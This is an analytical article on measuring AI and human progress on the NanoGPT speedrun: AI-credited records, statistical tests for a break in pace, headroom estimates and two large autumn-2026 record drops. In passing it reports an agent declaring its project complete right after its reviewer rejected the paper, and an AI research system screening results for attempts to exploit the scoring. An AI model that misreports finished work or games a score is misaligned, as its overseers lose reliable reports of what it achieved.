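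This calculation assumes that a cheaper harness would find the same improvements. A better harness might find more, for instance by keeping agents from stopping early. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), two agents working on research projects each stopped after spending less than half of their model budget. One declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own reviewer had rejected the paper again. METR's harness prompted agents to continue, so the agents behind its curves were more persistent than these two.

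Results also depend on how the budget is split between runs. *Infrathon* (2026), a benchmark in which agents speed up AI software, compares one long run with the best of two or four shorter runs that use the same total chip time. The long run won nine of 12 comparisons, including all four on whole systems. On small individual routines, the best of four short runs scored slightly higher, at 102.6 percent of the long run's result. METR tested only long runs, which was probably the right choice for a whole training program, although some of the gains on NanoGPT come from small routines.

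The starting code probably lowered the horizons because other AI systems had already improved it. Hiverge's system had contributed a speedup of about 1.2 percent, and another AI system, Locus, about 0.9 percent. Together, these speedups exceed the gain from either of METR's best agents, which might have found such improvements themselves if they had still been available. METR could have avoided this problem by starting from older code, but the models would then have been more likely to remember the solutions that came after it.

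### People working with AI

METR compared people working without AI to agents working alone, but many researchers work with AI. A curve for people with AI should lie above the other two if they choose well when to use it. People don't always choose well, and METR had earlier found that developers did worse with AI in some cases. In a February 2026 update, METR (2026) reported an effect of only 4 percent among newly recruited developers, with a confidence interval that included zero. The true benefit could be much larger, because the experiment missed some of the developers and tasks that AI would have helped most.

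The cost of AI work has to include the time people spend checking it. *GDPval* (2025), a benchmark of professional tasks, estimates this cost for experts who ask a model for a solution, review it, try again if it isn't good enough, and do the work themselves if no attempt succeeds. In the scenarios it covers, this approach could save time and money compared with working unaided.

The test closest to a speedrun is METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot study in which people had eight hours to speed up a program for fine-tuning a model. METR randomly assigned them to work with either Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. The Fable 5 users needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, so the newer model made them about 1.8 times as fast. At $150 an hour, that saves $540 of labour, not counting any difference in model fees. Nobody in this comparison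 worked without AI, so it measures progress between models but not how people with AI compare with people working alone.

If human contestants got more help from AI tools, the whole contest could speed up while the expenditure horizon of autonomous agents stayed the same. The human curve would also be harder to interpret, because some of the people whose hours METR estimated may have used AI tools.

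### Newer models

METR's expenditure horizons are out of date. The tests did not include Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Opus 5, as The Decoder noted, and METR's list of research notes up to mid-November 2026 contains no new horizon.

Prime Intellect's runs on the optimizer track give some idea of what a new test might find. Its *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* reports each model's best result after 24 hours, from a starting point of about 3,290 steps (inferred from the published scores). Fable 5 reached 3,010 steps, Opus 5 3,045, Opus 4.8 3,180 and GPT-5.5 3,234. The two newer models, Fable 5 and Opus 5, improved on the baseline by more than twice as much as Opus 4.8. If they also gained two to two and a half times as much as Opus 4.8 on the wall-clock track, their horizons would be roughly $7,000 to $9,000 at METR's human cost. This is a guess, because the tracks reward different work and equal time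 doesn't mean equal money.

More recent models can also change rank as the budget grows. In *Infrathon*, OpenAI's Astra led Anthropic's Claude by 84.0 points to 79.2 after a quarter of the budget, but Claude led by 89.6 to 80.0 after half. A comparison at only one of these budgets would have given a misleading impression of one of the models.

On some research tasks, the agent and human curves may no longer cross within the budgets tested so far. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) compared models with 24 experts on eight new AI research tasks, using the best human attempt on each task as the baseline. The experts and models designed the experiments and interpreted the results, while the same coding agent did all the programming. On average, Opus 5.5 needed less than half as much chip time as the best expert to reach the same score, and a run cost about a thirtieth as much. The confidence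 interval for its advantage in chip time is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37 times. Each attempt was also limited to 40 hours of chip time, so people might still overtake the model on a larger budget.

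## Testing for a break in the pace of records

Few people will pay for an experiment like METR's, but anyone can download the table of records and look for a change around the time AI systems arrived. The change might be in the size of AI-credited gains, in how often records fall, or in the slope of the whole series. Each needs its own test, because records can start to fall faster without the gain from any single record getting larger.

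### The dates, gains and gaps

*Modded-NanoGPT* gives dates and contributors for records up to number 41, set on 24 October 2025. Brunborg's list gives times for later records, but no dates or names. Record 62 dates to 20 January 2026, according to ClassicLarry's submission. METR identifies which records up to number 77 credit an AI system.

For gains as small as these, the log gain times 100 is almost the same as the percentage of time saved. Record 32 cut the time from 159.4 seconds to 157.5, which is a log gain of 0.0120 and a saving of 1.2 percent. The series below starts after record 21, set on 26 January 2025, because the much larger gains of 2024 would obscure the later ones.

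From record 21 to Hiverge's record 32, the first to credit an AI system, the gap between records averaged 21 days, but the median was only 5. Over the next nine records the average was 4.8 days and the median 3. The busy stretches before record 32 were therefore nearly as busy as those that came later. The main difference, and the change to look for, is that long gaps like the earlier ones of 118, 44 and 36 days stopped occurring.

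### Are AI-credited gains larger?

Four records up to March 2026 credit an AI system beside a person. All four systems were built by specialist teams for machine-learning research, and none was a general coding assistant. (A kernel is a low-level routine that runs on the chip.)

| Record | AI system | Main change | Time | Log gain × 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | Hiverge | Distributed training, skip connections | 159.4 → 157.5 s | 1.20 |
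| 60 | Locus | Combined kernel for the loss | 106.9 → 105.9 s | 0.94 |
| 69 | Aster | Memory access in kernels | 92.1 → 91.68 s | 0.46 |
| 72 | Station | Learning-rate floor, shorter sequences early on | 90.96 → 89.76 s | 1.33 |

These gains average 0.98 percent. The other 42 records from number 32 to number 77 average 1.37 percent.

A permutation test measures how often chance alone would produce such a difference. If AI credit were unrelated to the size of a gain, any four of the 46 records would be equally likely to be credited to an AI system. In about 73 percent of the 163,185 ways to choose four records, their average gain is at least 0.98 percent, so the one-sided p-value for larger AI gains is about 0.73. The data provide no evidence that AI-credited gains are larger.

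Record 62's very large gain of 5.5 percent strongly influences the averages. Comparing ranks avoids this. Ranked from smallest gain to largest, the AI-credited records are 6th, 19th, 28th and 34th of 46. Their average rank is about 22, compared with 23.5 expected by chance, and the p-value is about 0.6.

Both versions assume that a gain of a given size was equally likely at any point between September 2025 and March 2026. Comparing each AI-credited record only with the five records before it and the five after it relaxes that assumption. Hiverge's record was a larger gain than five of its ten neighbours, Locus's and Aster's were each larger than two, and Station's was larger than nine. In total, the AI-credited records were larger in 18 of 40 comparisons, close to half.

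The AI-set records look less impressive when compared with the same type of work. Locus and Aster both improved kernels, with an average gain of 0.7 percent. The five other records in the period that mention kernels in their descriptions average 1.7 percent. With only two records in one group and five in the other, the difference could easily be luck.

The companies' own figures can differ from the official ones. In *Aster*, Bicker (2026) reports that the system cut the record from 96.8 seconds to 95.2 in eight iterations, a gain of 1.6 percent. By the time the official table credited Aster, three more records had brought the time down to 92.1 seconds, and Aster's changes took off only another 0.42 seconds. One of those three records also involved retuned kernels, so some of Aster's improvements were probably no longer new. Using Aster's own figure raises the AI average to 1.28 percent, still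 slightly below the average for the other records.

None of this shows that AI-credited gains are smaller, either. The ratio of the typical AI-credited gain to the typical other gain has a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.4 to 1.8, based on comparing the logarithms of the gains, which have a standard deviation of about 0.71. Four AI-credited records are barely enough to make a doubling look doubtful, and the typical AI-credited gain could still be 50 percent larger or smaller than the typical other gain.

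### How deep the ideas were

A small gain could still come from an important idea. METR's April 2026 classification traces where each record's idea came from and grades how non-obvious the idea was.

| Depth | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Breakthrough | New research that others adopted widely | Muon optimizer (record 3) |
| Deep | Novel idea, or a non-obvious use of one from another field | Bigram hash embedding (record 62) |
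| Moderate | Adaptation that needs expertise | Batch size that grows in three phases (record 46) |
| Shallow | Using a library or adjusting settings | Upgrading PyTorch (record 7) |

Shallow and moderate changes together made training about 21 times as fast, out of a total speedup of 31 times, which is almost 90 percent of the progress on a log scale. Even a shallow change can be important. Record 12, for instance, gained about 30 percent mostly by moving the code to a newly released PyTorch feature.

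METR graded the four AI-credited records as shallow to moderate and classed none as inventions, which are records whose core idea came from the contest itself. METR declined to conclude that this shows a limit on what AI systems can do, because four recent human records picked at random might look much the same. About a third of the records since January 2025 were inventions, so four picked at random would include none about one time in five. It would take eight AI-credited records in a row without an invention to bring that probability below 5 percent.

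The grades themselves are matters of judgment, and the credit lines don't show how much the human co-contributors steered the AI systems.

### Recursive's system and other results outside the table

The largest AI gain announced on the wall-clock track up to June 2026 is missing from the official series. On 11 June, Recursive reported a time of 77.5 seconds, compared with a previous best of 79.7. The time in Wang's post is slightly faster, at 77.34 seconds. Recursive's *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* (2026) describes a system that proposes an idea, writes the code, runs an experiment, checks the result and uses it to choose the next experiment. The system pursues many lines of research at once, combines the promising ones, and screens results for noise and for attempts to exploit the scoring.

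Those times correspond to log gains of 2.8 and 3.0 percent. Only four of the 46 records from number 32 to number 77 had larger gains. Adding Recursive's result to the four AI-credited records would raise their average to between 1.35 and 1.39 percent, about the same as the average for everyone else's records. One result can therefore remove the whole difference, and adding it isn't neutral, because a company is more likely to announce a large gain than a small one. METR also complains that, among AI contributions generally, successes are the ones that get published.

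Recursive's other results make a lucky run a less likely explanation. In one benchmark, entrants have five minutes on a single chip to train a small model to the lowest loss, measured in bits per byte of text. Several dozen people with hundreds of AI agents had already worked on it together. Recursive removed some minor exploits from their best solution, ran it with ten seeds and got an average of 0.9372. Its own system reached 0.9109. Starting from a much more basic program, the system reached 0.9344, although the company concedes that the underlying AI models may have known many public techniques. On a set of 235 kernels, the system closed 18 percent of the remaining distance to an estimated hardware limit. Recursive's announcement compares scores but not attempts, so these results support a claim about the system's output but not the per-attempt claim.

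*Progress over Points* (2025) reports another result that METR's four records don't include. Its system used o3, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2025, for 90 iterations on the leading code of August 2025 and beat the best time by a margin similar to earlier human gains. Brunborg's list has no credit lines for records after number 77, so a forecaster would have to look up each submission to extend the test.

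### Do records come more often?

The simplest test compares the Poisson rates of records before and after a possible break. Hiverge's record, on 11 September 2025, sets the date of the break, so it counts toward neither rate. The last row ends on 11 June 2026, when Recursive still named record 83 as the previous best.

| Period | Days | New records | Records per month | Average log gain × 100 | Log gain × 100 per month |
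|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 January to 11 September 2025 | 228 | 10 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| 11 September 2025 to 20 January 2026 | 131 | 30 | 7.0 | 1.5 | 10.7 |
| 20 January to 11 June 2026 | 142 | 21 | 4.5 | 1.0 | 4.7 |

In the first two rows, 30 of the 40 records fell in the second period. If the rate had stayed the same, each record would have had a 131 in 359 chance of falling in that period. The expected number would then have been about 14.6, and the probability of 30 or more would have been less than one in a million.

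Records come in bursts, so the monthly counts vary more than that calculation allows. The ratio of their variance to their average, which would be 1 for a Poisson distribution, was 2.0 from February to August 2025 and 5.6 with September and October included. A standard correction divides the z-score, here 5.1, by the square root of this ratio, which gives a p-value of about 0.0002 with the lower ratio and 0.016 with the higher one. Using the higher ratio is arguably too cautious, because any real break is then counted as normal variation.

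So the pace probably rose, and *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* also notes a recent speedup. But AI-credited records can't directly account for it, because only one of the 30 records in the busiest period, Locus's, credits an AI system. Leaving out that record lowers the rate from 7.0 records a month to 6.7. The average gain per record changed much less than the rate, so the speedup came mostly from more records.

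Testing for a break at the first AI-credited record also favours a positive result. The table lists an AI system only when it sets a record, and records cluster in time, so the first AI-credited record was likely to fall in a busy period whether or not AI contributed to the faster pace.

### Does the trend line bend?

An interrupted time series fits one trend before a chosen date and another after it. For the speedrun, the equation could be

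−ln R_t = a + bt + cD_t + d(t − T)D_t + e_t,

where R_t is the record at time t and T is the date of the first AI-credited record. D_t is 0 before T and 1 from then on, and e_t is the error. The coefficient b is the old pace, c is any immediate jump and d is the change in pace, which matters most here.

Working with the gains themselves is safer than fitting this to one value per day. The record changed only 62 times over the 501 days in the table above, but a daily fit would count each day as a separate piece of evidence. Each day's record is normally the same as the day before's, so the errors are strongly correlated and the usual standard errors come out far too small.

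The old pace was a log gain of 0.017 a month, and the average after 11 September was 0.076, so d is about 0.059. The standard error is about 0.015 if records arrive independently, and about 0.030 if they come in bursts as strong as the higher ratio above implies. The evidence for a break therefore ranges from strong to borderline, depending on how much the records cluster. The estimate also depends on where the series ends. Stopping on 20 January gives a d of 0.090, and continuing through the two very large records of autumn 2026 would change it greatly.

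A change-point test doesn't fix the date in advance. It tries every date and keeps the one that fits best. For record counts, the fit of a date is

2[n₁ ln(n₁/t₁) + n₂ ln(n₂/t₂) − n ln(n/t)],

with n₁ records in the t₁ days before the date, n₂ in the t₂ days after it, and n and t for the whole period. This is twice the logarithm of the likelihood ratio between two rates and one. The table covers records 22 to 62.

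| Possible date of the change | Records before | Records from then on | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 May 2025 | 0 in 118 days | 41 in 241 days | 32.7 |
| 13 July 2025 | 3 in 168 days | 38 in 191 days | 31.1 |
| 23 August 2025 | 6 in 209 days | 35 in 150 days | 33.4 |
| 3 September 2025 | 7 in 220 days | 34 in 139 days | 33.9 |
| 11 September 2025 (first AI credit) | 10 in 228 days | 31 in 131 days | 26.0 |

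The best-fitting date for a break is 3 September, eight days before Hiverge's record of 11 September, and several earlier dates fit almost as well. The date AI arrived fits worst of the five. The 20 percent drop in the title of *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* matches the fall from 178 seconds to 141.5 between 13 July and 4 October. On a log scale, nearly half of that fall came before Hiverge's record.

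A date chosen by trying many must meet a higher threshold than one named beforehand, because one of the many will often fit well by chance. At the 5 percent level, the threshold is 3.84 for a date named beforehand and about 8.7 for a date chosen from anywhere in the middle 70 percent of the period. Dividing the fits by 5.6 to allow for strong bursts leaves 6.1 for 3 September, the date chosen from the data, and 4.6 for 11 September, the AI date. 3 September now fails its threshold, while 11 September passes the lower one for a date named beforehand. With the milder correction of 2.0, both pass easily.

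The higher threshold also applies when someone notices a speedup on a chart and then looks for an AI announcement near it. The fairest test is to simulate many series from a null model that includes bursts, search each one for its best break date, and compare the real result with the simulated results.

### How many records would be enough

Power is the probability that a test detects an effect of a given size when the effect is real. The usual target is 80 percent. For the size of gains, with a one-sided 5 percent test and the 42 other records as the comparison, the required number n of AI-credited records follows from

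0.71² × (1/n + 1/42) = (ln k / 2.49)²,

where k is the true ratio of AI gains to other gains, 0.71 is the standard deviation mentioned earlier, and 2.49 combines the 5 percent threshold with the 80 percent target.

| True size of AI-credited gains | AI-credited records needed |
|---|---|
| 3 times the others | 3 |
| 2 times | 8 |
| 1.5 times | about 35 |
| 1.25 times | No number is enough |

The last row is impossible because the 42 comparison records are too noisy to reveal an advantage below about 31 percent. With the four existing records, the test had just under a 60 percent chance of detecting a real doubling. A forecaster who expects AI systems to be somewhat better than people, rather than twice as good, will learn almost nothing from this test for years.

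Detecting a change in pace takes more data. If records arrive independently, a forecaster needs about 19 in one period and 39 in the next, equally long period to detect a doubling. At an initial pace of 4.5 records a month, that takes a little over four months on each side of the suspected break. If records come in bursts, the numbers needed grow in proportion to the variance ratio, to 39 and 77 at the lower ratio and about 110 and 220 at the higher one. If AI-credited records accounted for the whole increase, there would have to be between about 20 and 110 of them.

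AI systems set three of the 45 records after Hiverge's, which makes the total 7 percent larger than it would have been without those three. Detecting a 7 percent rise in pace would take about 2,500 records in the earlier period alone.

The rate of AI-credited records is more practical to watch. Those three records came in roughly six months. If another six months brought ten more, a one-sided test for a rise in the rate would give a p-value just under 0.05, although the rise could still be due only to more companies entering.

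### What else changed in 2025 and 2026

Even a clear break in September 2025 would have several possible causes, since AI systems weren't the only new arrivals.

The most visible was the contributor ClassicLarry, who set a first record on 13 July 2025 and then six of the nine records that followed Hiverge's. Other contributors set the remaining three in those 43 days, or about two a month, which is not far above the old rate.

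New software arrived at about the same time. The PyTorch upgrade of July 2025 gained 2.4 percent. Record 29, on 3 September, gained 2.9 percent, mainly by adopting the third version of FlashAttention, a library that speeds up one of the slowest parts of the model. A later PyTorch release gained another 1.1 percent in early 2026. The first two gains were larger than any credited to AI, and both came before 11 September.

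Publicity about one record can attract the person who sets the next, which is one reason records come in bursts. The newcomer dhruvji, in *[New Record] Removing H2D Movement in Bigram Hash Embedding (-0.2s)*, reports finding the contest through a tweet about record 62. Publicity may also attract AI companies, since a company looking for a showcase has good reason to pick a contest that people are watching. In that case, the leaderboard's activity would have drawn in the AI systems, rather than the AI systems causing the activity.

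Free computing also makes entry easier. djdumpling thanks two people for providing the chips used for record 82, which grew out of a university class. No table lists how much free computing contestants received, or when.

A comparison series can help narrow the causes of a burst of records. The contest's track for a larger model has nearly the same rules, but *Modded-NanoGPT* lists no record on it between 22 April and 24 October 2025, while the main track gained 20. People on both tracks had better libraries and better AI assistants, which suggests that the burst had more to do with where a few people chose to spend their time than with better tools. However, the larger model also costs more to train, which may have kept people away.

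### Why there is no untreated comparison group

All these tests assume that records without an AI credit show how the contest would have gone without AI. That assumption was false by 2026 and may never have been true.

The table credits record 82, the XSA change, to students. Their ideas came partly from recent papers and partly from research sessions with Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. They also drew on the leaderboard of Parameter Golf, where XSA had already done well and most entrants said they used AI coding agents. The record is AI-assisted in the terms used here, but the table has no way to mark it as such. djdumpling happened to describe the process in a blog post, which most contributors don't write.

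Uncredited AI help in the comparison records hides an AI advantage. Suppose that AI involvement doubles a typical gain, and that half of the 42 comparison records had as much AI help as the AI-credited ones. With gains compared on a log scale, the measured advantage would shrink from 100 percent to 41 percent, and detecting it would take nearly 70 AI-credited records instead of eight. A comparison based on credit lines could then find no difference even though AI had affected records throughout the contest.

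The two groups also affect each other through the shared code. Everyone who entered after September 2025 started from a program that already contained Hiverge's changes, so a human contributor may have built on an AI system's work without knowing it. An AI system can also make an improvement that a person would have found a week later, which lowers the human gains without raising the total. People can reduce an AI system's gains in the same way. Aster lost most of its reported gain, apparently to people working on similar parts of the program.

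Using only older records as the comparison doesn't solve this problem. Contributors in 2024 had weaker AI tools, but they also had years of unused published research to draw on, and their average gain was about ten times as large. The 2025 records before Hiverge's are a better match in size, but there are only ten of them after record 21, and coding assistants were already common by then.

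## Saturation and records that change the task

A 1 percent gain is harder to achieve when a contest is running out of headroom, the improvement still possible under its rules, but the comparisons so far treat all 1 percent gains as much the same. By July 2026 there was some reason to think the wall-clock track was running out of headroom, since METR doubted that the human effort needed for a 1 percent gain would stay constant for much longer. But in September and October, two entries cut the record time by 90 percent.

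### What shrinking headroom does to a comparison

Suppose nobody can train the model in less than 60 seconds, and two equally able entrants each remove 10 percent of the time above that floor. The first enters when the record is 160 seconds and cuts it to 150, a log gain of 0.065. The second enters when the record is 70 seconds and cuts it to 69, a log gain of 0.014. If the first is a person and the second is an AI system, the AI looks less than a quarter as good by this measure, even though the two differ only in when they entered.

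The obvious correction is to measure how much of the headroom each entrant used up, with −ln((R_new − F)/(R_old − F)), where F is the floor. This gives 0.105 for both entrants, but the result is very sensitive to F. If the floor is really 65 seconds, the early entrant's gain becomes 0.11 and the late entrant's becomes 0.22.

Late gains are also harder to detect. One percent of a three-minute record is 1.8 seconds, but one percent of a 6.7-second record is 0.07. If run times scatter by 0.15 seconds, as they roughly did in the XSA comparison, a test at the 1 percent level needs about 100 runs of each version to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the smaller difference. (Shorter runs may scatter less, which would reduce the number.)

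Low headroom can also make an AI system look more capable than it is. Once the big ideas have been used, mostly small adjustments remain, and Prime Intellect found its agents very good at searching through settings and combining known methods. An agent can therefore take the lead by tuning. But its lead doesn't show that the contest is saturated. When the company's agent led the optimizer track in May 2026, it led by a log gain of 0.02. The later human record of 2,600 steps is another 0.12 below the agent's result on the log scale, so a gain six times as large was still available.

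Scores that use the human record as a ceiling have the same weakness. Prime Intellect grades its later runs by how much of the gap between the starting code and the human record they closed. Fable 5's best run reached 2,726 steps after 8.7 days and scores 81.7 percent. Opus 5's run reached 2,920 steps and scores 53.6 percent. Against June's record of 2,925 steps, the same runs would have scored about 155 and 101 percent.

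### Estimating the floor

The usual way to estimate a floor is to fit a curve that flattens out above zero:

R_n = F + (R_0 − F)e^(−kn)

Here R_n is the time after n more records, F is the floor and k is the rate at which the headroom shrinks. Three equally spaced records are enough for a rough fit, because the distance above the floor shrinks by the same factor over each interval. This means that (R₂ − F)² = (R₁ − F)(R₃ − F), which gives

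F = (R₁R₃ − R₂²) / (R₁ + R₃ − 2R₂).

The table applies this to the times in Brunborg's list. Each row ends at record 78, the code METR's agents started from, and the rows differ only in how far back they go.

| Records used | Times in seconds | Estimated floor |
|---|---|---|
| 28, 53, 78 | 168.7, 119.3, 85.56 | 13 s |
| 38, 58, 78 | 148.6, 109.2, 85.56 | 50 s |
| 48, 63, 78 | 130.2, 99.0, 85.56 | 75 s |
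| 58, 68, 78 | 109.2, 92.1, 85.56 | 82 s |

A forecaster who looked back only 20 records would have concluded that the contest was nearly over. The record time fell below the 82-second floor four records later and below the 75-second floor by record 88, and the two large entries in the autumn took it below the other two floors. Fitting the curve to every record in the window would make the estimates vary less, but the forecaster would still have to decide where the window starts.

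The floor is hard to estimate because it has almost no effect on the curve until the record gets close to it. Suppose two contests have records of 100 seconds, and the next record in each is 1.4 percent faster. The first contest has no floor, and the second has a floor of 50 seconds. After ten records, the times are 86.9 and 87.6 seconds. Gains on the NanoGPT speedrun vary enough to move the tenth record by nearly 4 seconds either way, so the difference would be too small to detect. After 50 records, the times are 49 and 62 seconds, which a forecaster could probably tell apart, but by then the second contest's record is already three-quarters of the way from 100 seconds to its floor.

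A limit calculated from the task itself is more useful than one extrapolated from records. In an image contest, for example, wrong labels in the test set cap the accuracy a method can reach without cheating. A timed contest has such a limit if its rules require a certain amount of computing, which the wall-clock track's rules don't.

### How limits in athletics have fared

Statisticians have estimated ultimate records in athletics for decades. In *Records in Athletics Through Extreme-Value Theory*, John Einmahl and Jan Magnus (2008) used athletes' personal bests to measure how quickly results become rarer near the top, rather than extrapolating over time. Results above a high threshold u approximately follow a generalized Pareto distribution with scale σ and shape γ. If γ is negative, the distribution ends at u − σ/γ, which is the estimated ultimate record. If γ is zero or positive, the distribution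 has no endpoint.

This method doesn't require guessing the shape of progress, but the estimated limit depends heavily on γ. With σ equal to 1, a γ of −0.2 puts the limit 5 units above the threshold, and a γ of −0.1 puts it 10 units above. For the men's 100 metres, Einmahl and Magnus estimated a limit of 9.29 seconds. Einmahl and Sander Smeets later used newer data and estimated 9.51. Usain Bolt's 9.58, from 2009, is 0.07 seconds slower than the second estimate.

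The marathon estimate put the men's limit at 2:04:06, but Haile Gebrselassie ran 2:03:59 in September 2008, the year the paper appeared. He did so before runners switched to much springier shoes, so the first failure was probably an ordinary error of estimation. By October 2023, after the switch, Kelvin Kiptum had lowered the record to 2:00:35. The later times show a different problem, because Einmahl and Magnus had said that their limits assumed the knowledge and equipment of the time, and runners' methods had since changed.

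### From 67.6 seconds to 6.7

The NanoGPT record had stalled once before, staying near three minutes from January to July 2025, but it then fell by a fifth in about three months. Later gains showed no sign of a floor either. The average log gain was about 0.013 for records 22 to 77 and 0.017 for the next 14, which brought the time down to 67.56 seconds.

In September 2026 Deven Pietrzak cut that to 39.9 seconds, a log gain of 0.53. The summary in Brunborg's list names six changes or groups of changes. Several save computing that contributes little to learning:

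- Sampled softmax in the early stages. The model normally scores every token in a vocabulary of about 50,000 before it predicts the next one. Sampled softmax scores the correct token and only a sample of the others, which gives rougher feedback for much less work.
- Fewer layers, and narrower vectors in parts of the attention mechanism, which compares tokens with each other.
- Eight-bit arithmetic throughout the feed-forward layers, in both directions of training.
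- Recording the whole training step as one fixed sequence of chip operations, so that the chips don't wait for instructions.

Pietrzak also used a set of optimizer changes called ANVIL and a lookup table with 84.6 million rows. A fixed formula assigns each short sequence of tokens to a row, and the model learns the numbers in that row along with its other parameters. The table is sparse, meaning each token uses only a few rows, so a bigger table takes more memory but hardly any more arithmetic. With only 16 numbers in each row, it would have 1.35 billion parameters, about ten times as many as the smallest GPT-2. The table extends an idea from record 62, whose smaller table for pairs of tokens produced one of the largest gains of the previous year.

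The record also combines six changes, which makes it look more exceptional than it might have if they had been made one at a time. If they contributed equally, each would account for a gain of 0.088, about the same as the largest single gain between January 2025 and September 2026 (0.085).

Brunborg's run of 28 October took 6.7 seconds, a log gain of 1.78, which is more than the combined 1.68 from all the earlier records since January 2025, including Pietrzak's. The machine that holds the eight graphics chips also has ordinary processors, which had been mostly idle during training. Brunborg uses these processors to build a table of the tokens that follow each sequence in 37 billion tokens of training data. During training and testing, the model receives the most common continuations as hints, and it learns how much weight to give them.

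The method works because neural networks learn poorly from text they have seen only once or twice, while a lookup table needs only one exposure. Brunborg cites research showing that a single exposure to a fact barely changes a model and that models rarely memorize text that appears once. The validation text includes passages from *Moby-Dick* and *The Merchant of Venice* that occur one to five times in the 37 billion tokens, and most likely never in the much smaller amount of text the network trains on. On these and similar passages, a model without hints has a loss of 3.4 to 4.6, which means it gives the correct token a probability of about 1 to 3 percent. With hints, the loss is 0.03 to 0.19, and the probability is 83 to 97 percent. Most of the total gain comes from more ordinary text, such as birthday wishes and advertisements.

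Both results carry one person's name, and Brunborg describes the second in the first person. Under the grades used earlier, the authorship of both is unknown, so they can't count as autonomous records or as examples of what people achieve without AI.

The two runs also differ in status. Brunborg lists the 39.9-second run as the standing record and calls the 6.7-second run a new world record, but the contest's maintainer decides whether to accept it. Until the official record table includes it, a forecaster should enter 6.7 seconds as an announced result. A reviewer would want to confirm how much of the table-building is included in the measured time, since reading 37 billion tokens in 6.7 seconds would mean reading 5.5 billion a second.

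### How surprising the two jumps were

Before September, a forecaster could have fitted a distribution to the 70 log gains since record 21 and estimated the probability of a gain of 0.53. The estimate would have depended almost entirely on the assumed shape of the distribution's tail.

| Assumption about the gains | Chance of 0.53 or more, per record | Chance of 1.78 or more, per record |
|---|---|---|
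| Log-normal, fitted to all 70 | 1 in 5 million | 1 in 60 billion |
| Log-normal, with the wider spread of Erdil and Sevilla's video-game records | 1 in 17,000 | 1 in 4 million |
| Power law, fitted to the ten largest | 1 in 12,000 | 1 in 230,000 |

The first row is a smooth null, which assumes the future looks like the recent past. It fits the 70 gains reasonably well but is still off by a huge factor, because those gains contain almost no information about events this rare. The heavier tails in the other two rows do much better, but two such jumps in a row would still be close to impossible under them.

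The data did not justify these odds. After 70 records without a jump, the 95 percent upper limit on the chance of a jump is 4.2 percent per record, or about 1 in 24. There were also several gains above 20 percent in the contest's first year, when entrants were introducing whole new methods. A null fitted only to the quieter period that followed could not account for another new method.

It is better to model ordinary gains and occasional jumps as separate processes, and to state how little is known about the jumps. Two jumps in 72 improvements suggest a rate of 2.8 percent per record, with a 95 percent interval from 0.3 to about 10 percent. The chance of at least one more jump in the next 20 records is then 43 percent, but the data are consistent with anything from 7 to 87 percent. Even this estimate is somewhat circular, since nobody would have thought to estimate the rate if the jumps hadn't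 happened.

A single jump of this size can distort a comparison between AI systems and people. If an AI company had submitted Pietrzak's changes, which cut the time by 41 percent, that one record would have raised the average AI-credited gain from about 1 percent to about 9 percent. This is another reason to compare ranks rather than averages, and to report any jump separately and explain how it came about.

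### Fixed rules and a different skill

Brunborg's method appears to fit the contest's stated aim. *Modded-NanoGPT* states that the goal is "to obtain a probability model of language" that gives a high enough probability to the first 10,485,760 validation tokens. That wording does not require all the probability to come from a neural network. The score is also still the number of seconds needed to reach the target.

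The work needed to get the score has changed, though. Earlier entrants mostly tried to get more learning out of each operation on the graphics chips. Pietrzak's table shifted some of the work from arithmetic to memory, and Brunborg's shifted more of it to idle processors and a far larger body of text. Building Brunborg's table quickly takes skill in database engineering as much as skill in designing training methods.

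The target has also become a weaker guide to the quality of the finished model, because two models with the same score can differ a good deal on text that doesn't repeat. If hints reduced the loss to 0.1 on a tenth of the tokens, a model could average 3.63 on the rest and still reach 3.28 overall. It would then give the correct token a probability of about 1 in 38 on the remaining text, compared with 1 in 27 for a model that had a loss of 3.28 throughout.

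Such a record belongs in a test of the record claim or the pace claim, because the rules define the contest and the run presumably obeys them. For judging whether AI systems are getting better at training research, it is safer to split the series and compare entrants only with others who worked on the same kind of solution. The optimizer track provides a partial check because it fixes the model and the data, which rules out both lookup tables. If AI systems improve on both tracks, a newly exploited resource on one of them can't be the whole explanation.

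### Exhausted headroom or an exhausted approach

A leaderboard can be flat because little improvement is possible by any method, or because everyone is using a method that can't be improved much further. The record times look the same either way, so telling the two cases apart requires other evidence.

| Evidence | Points to exhausted headroom | Points to an exhausted approach |
|---|---|---|
| A limit calculated from the task | The record is close to it | The record is far from it, or no such limit exists |
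| Entrants using unrelated methods | They end up with similar scores | Nobody has seriously tried an unrelated method |
| Chips, memory, processors and data | All are in full use | Something is idle |
| Ideas from neighbouring contests | They no longer help | They still produce records |

In August 2026, all four rows indicated at worst an exhausted approach. The rules implied no useful minimum time. Nearly everyone worked from the same inherited code, so their similar results were weak evidence about other methods. The ordinary processors were idle, and XSA had recently produced a record after doing well in Parameter Golf. A forecaster who checked these things would have had good reason to expect more progress, though probably not a tenfold speedup within two months.

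A new approach also makes easy gains available again. Code built around a large lookup table may be where the original code was in 2024, with many settings that nobody has tuned. An AI system that enters now could post gains of 5 or 10 percent without being any better than the systems that struggled to gain 1 percent in July. The fair comparison is between the AI system's gains and those people make on the same code in the same weeks.

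## Running agents from a fixed starting point

Leaderboards rarely allow a fair comparison, because entrants arrive when they like and build on the previous entrant's work. An experimenter can make the comparison fair by giving several AI models the same starting code, chips and time, and can keep every log so that nobody has to guess how many attempts failed or what they cost. Repeating the experiment with each new model is the most direct way to look for a capability shift.

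Such an experiment shows less about how AI systems compare with people unless people take part too. Most of the studies below still compare AI systems with the public record, which people set over months, with internet access and an unknown number of attempts.

### Choices that shape the result

The starting record determines how many easy improvements are left and how many later improvements the model may already know. METR recommends starting from code that contains little work by earlier agents and has no successors that the model knows about. These two aims conflict, as METR's own choice of record 78 showed.

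METR would also prefer models whose developers haven't trained them on the contest, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has disclosed whether it does this kind of training. Training models on speedruns is an obvious idea, and Bakouch (2026) recommends it in *the era of (auto) research*, with a reward for beating the last record.

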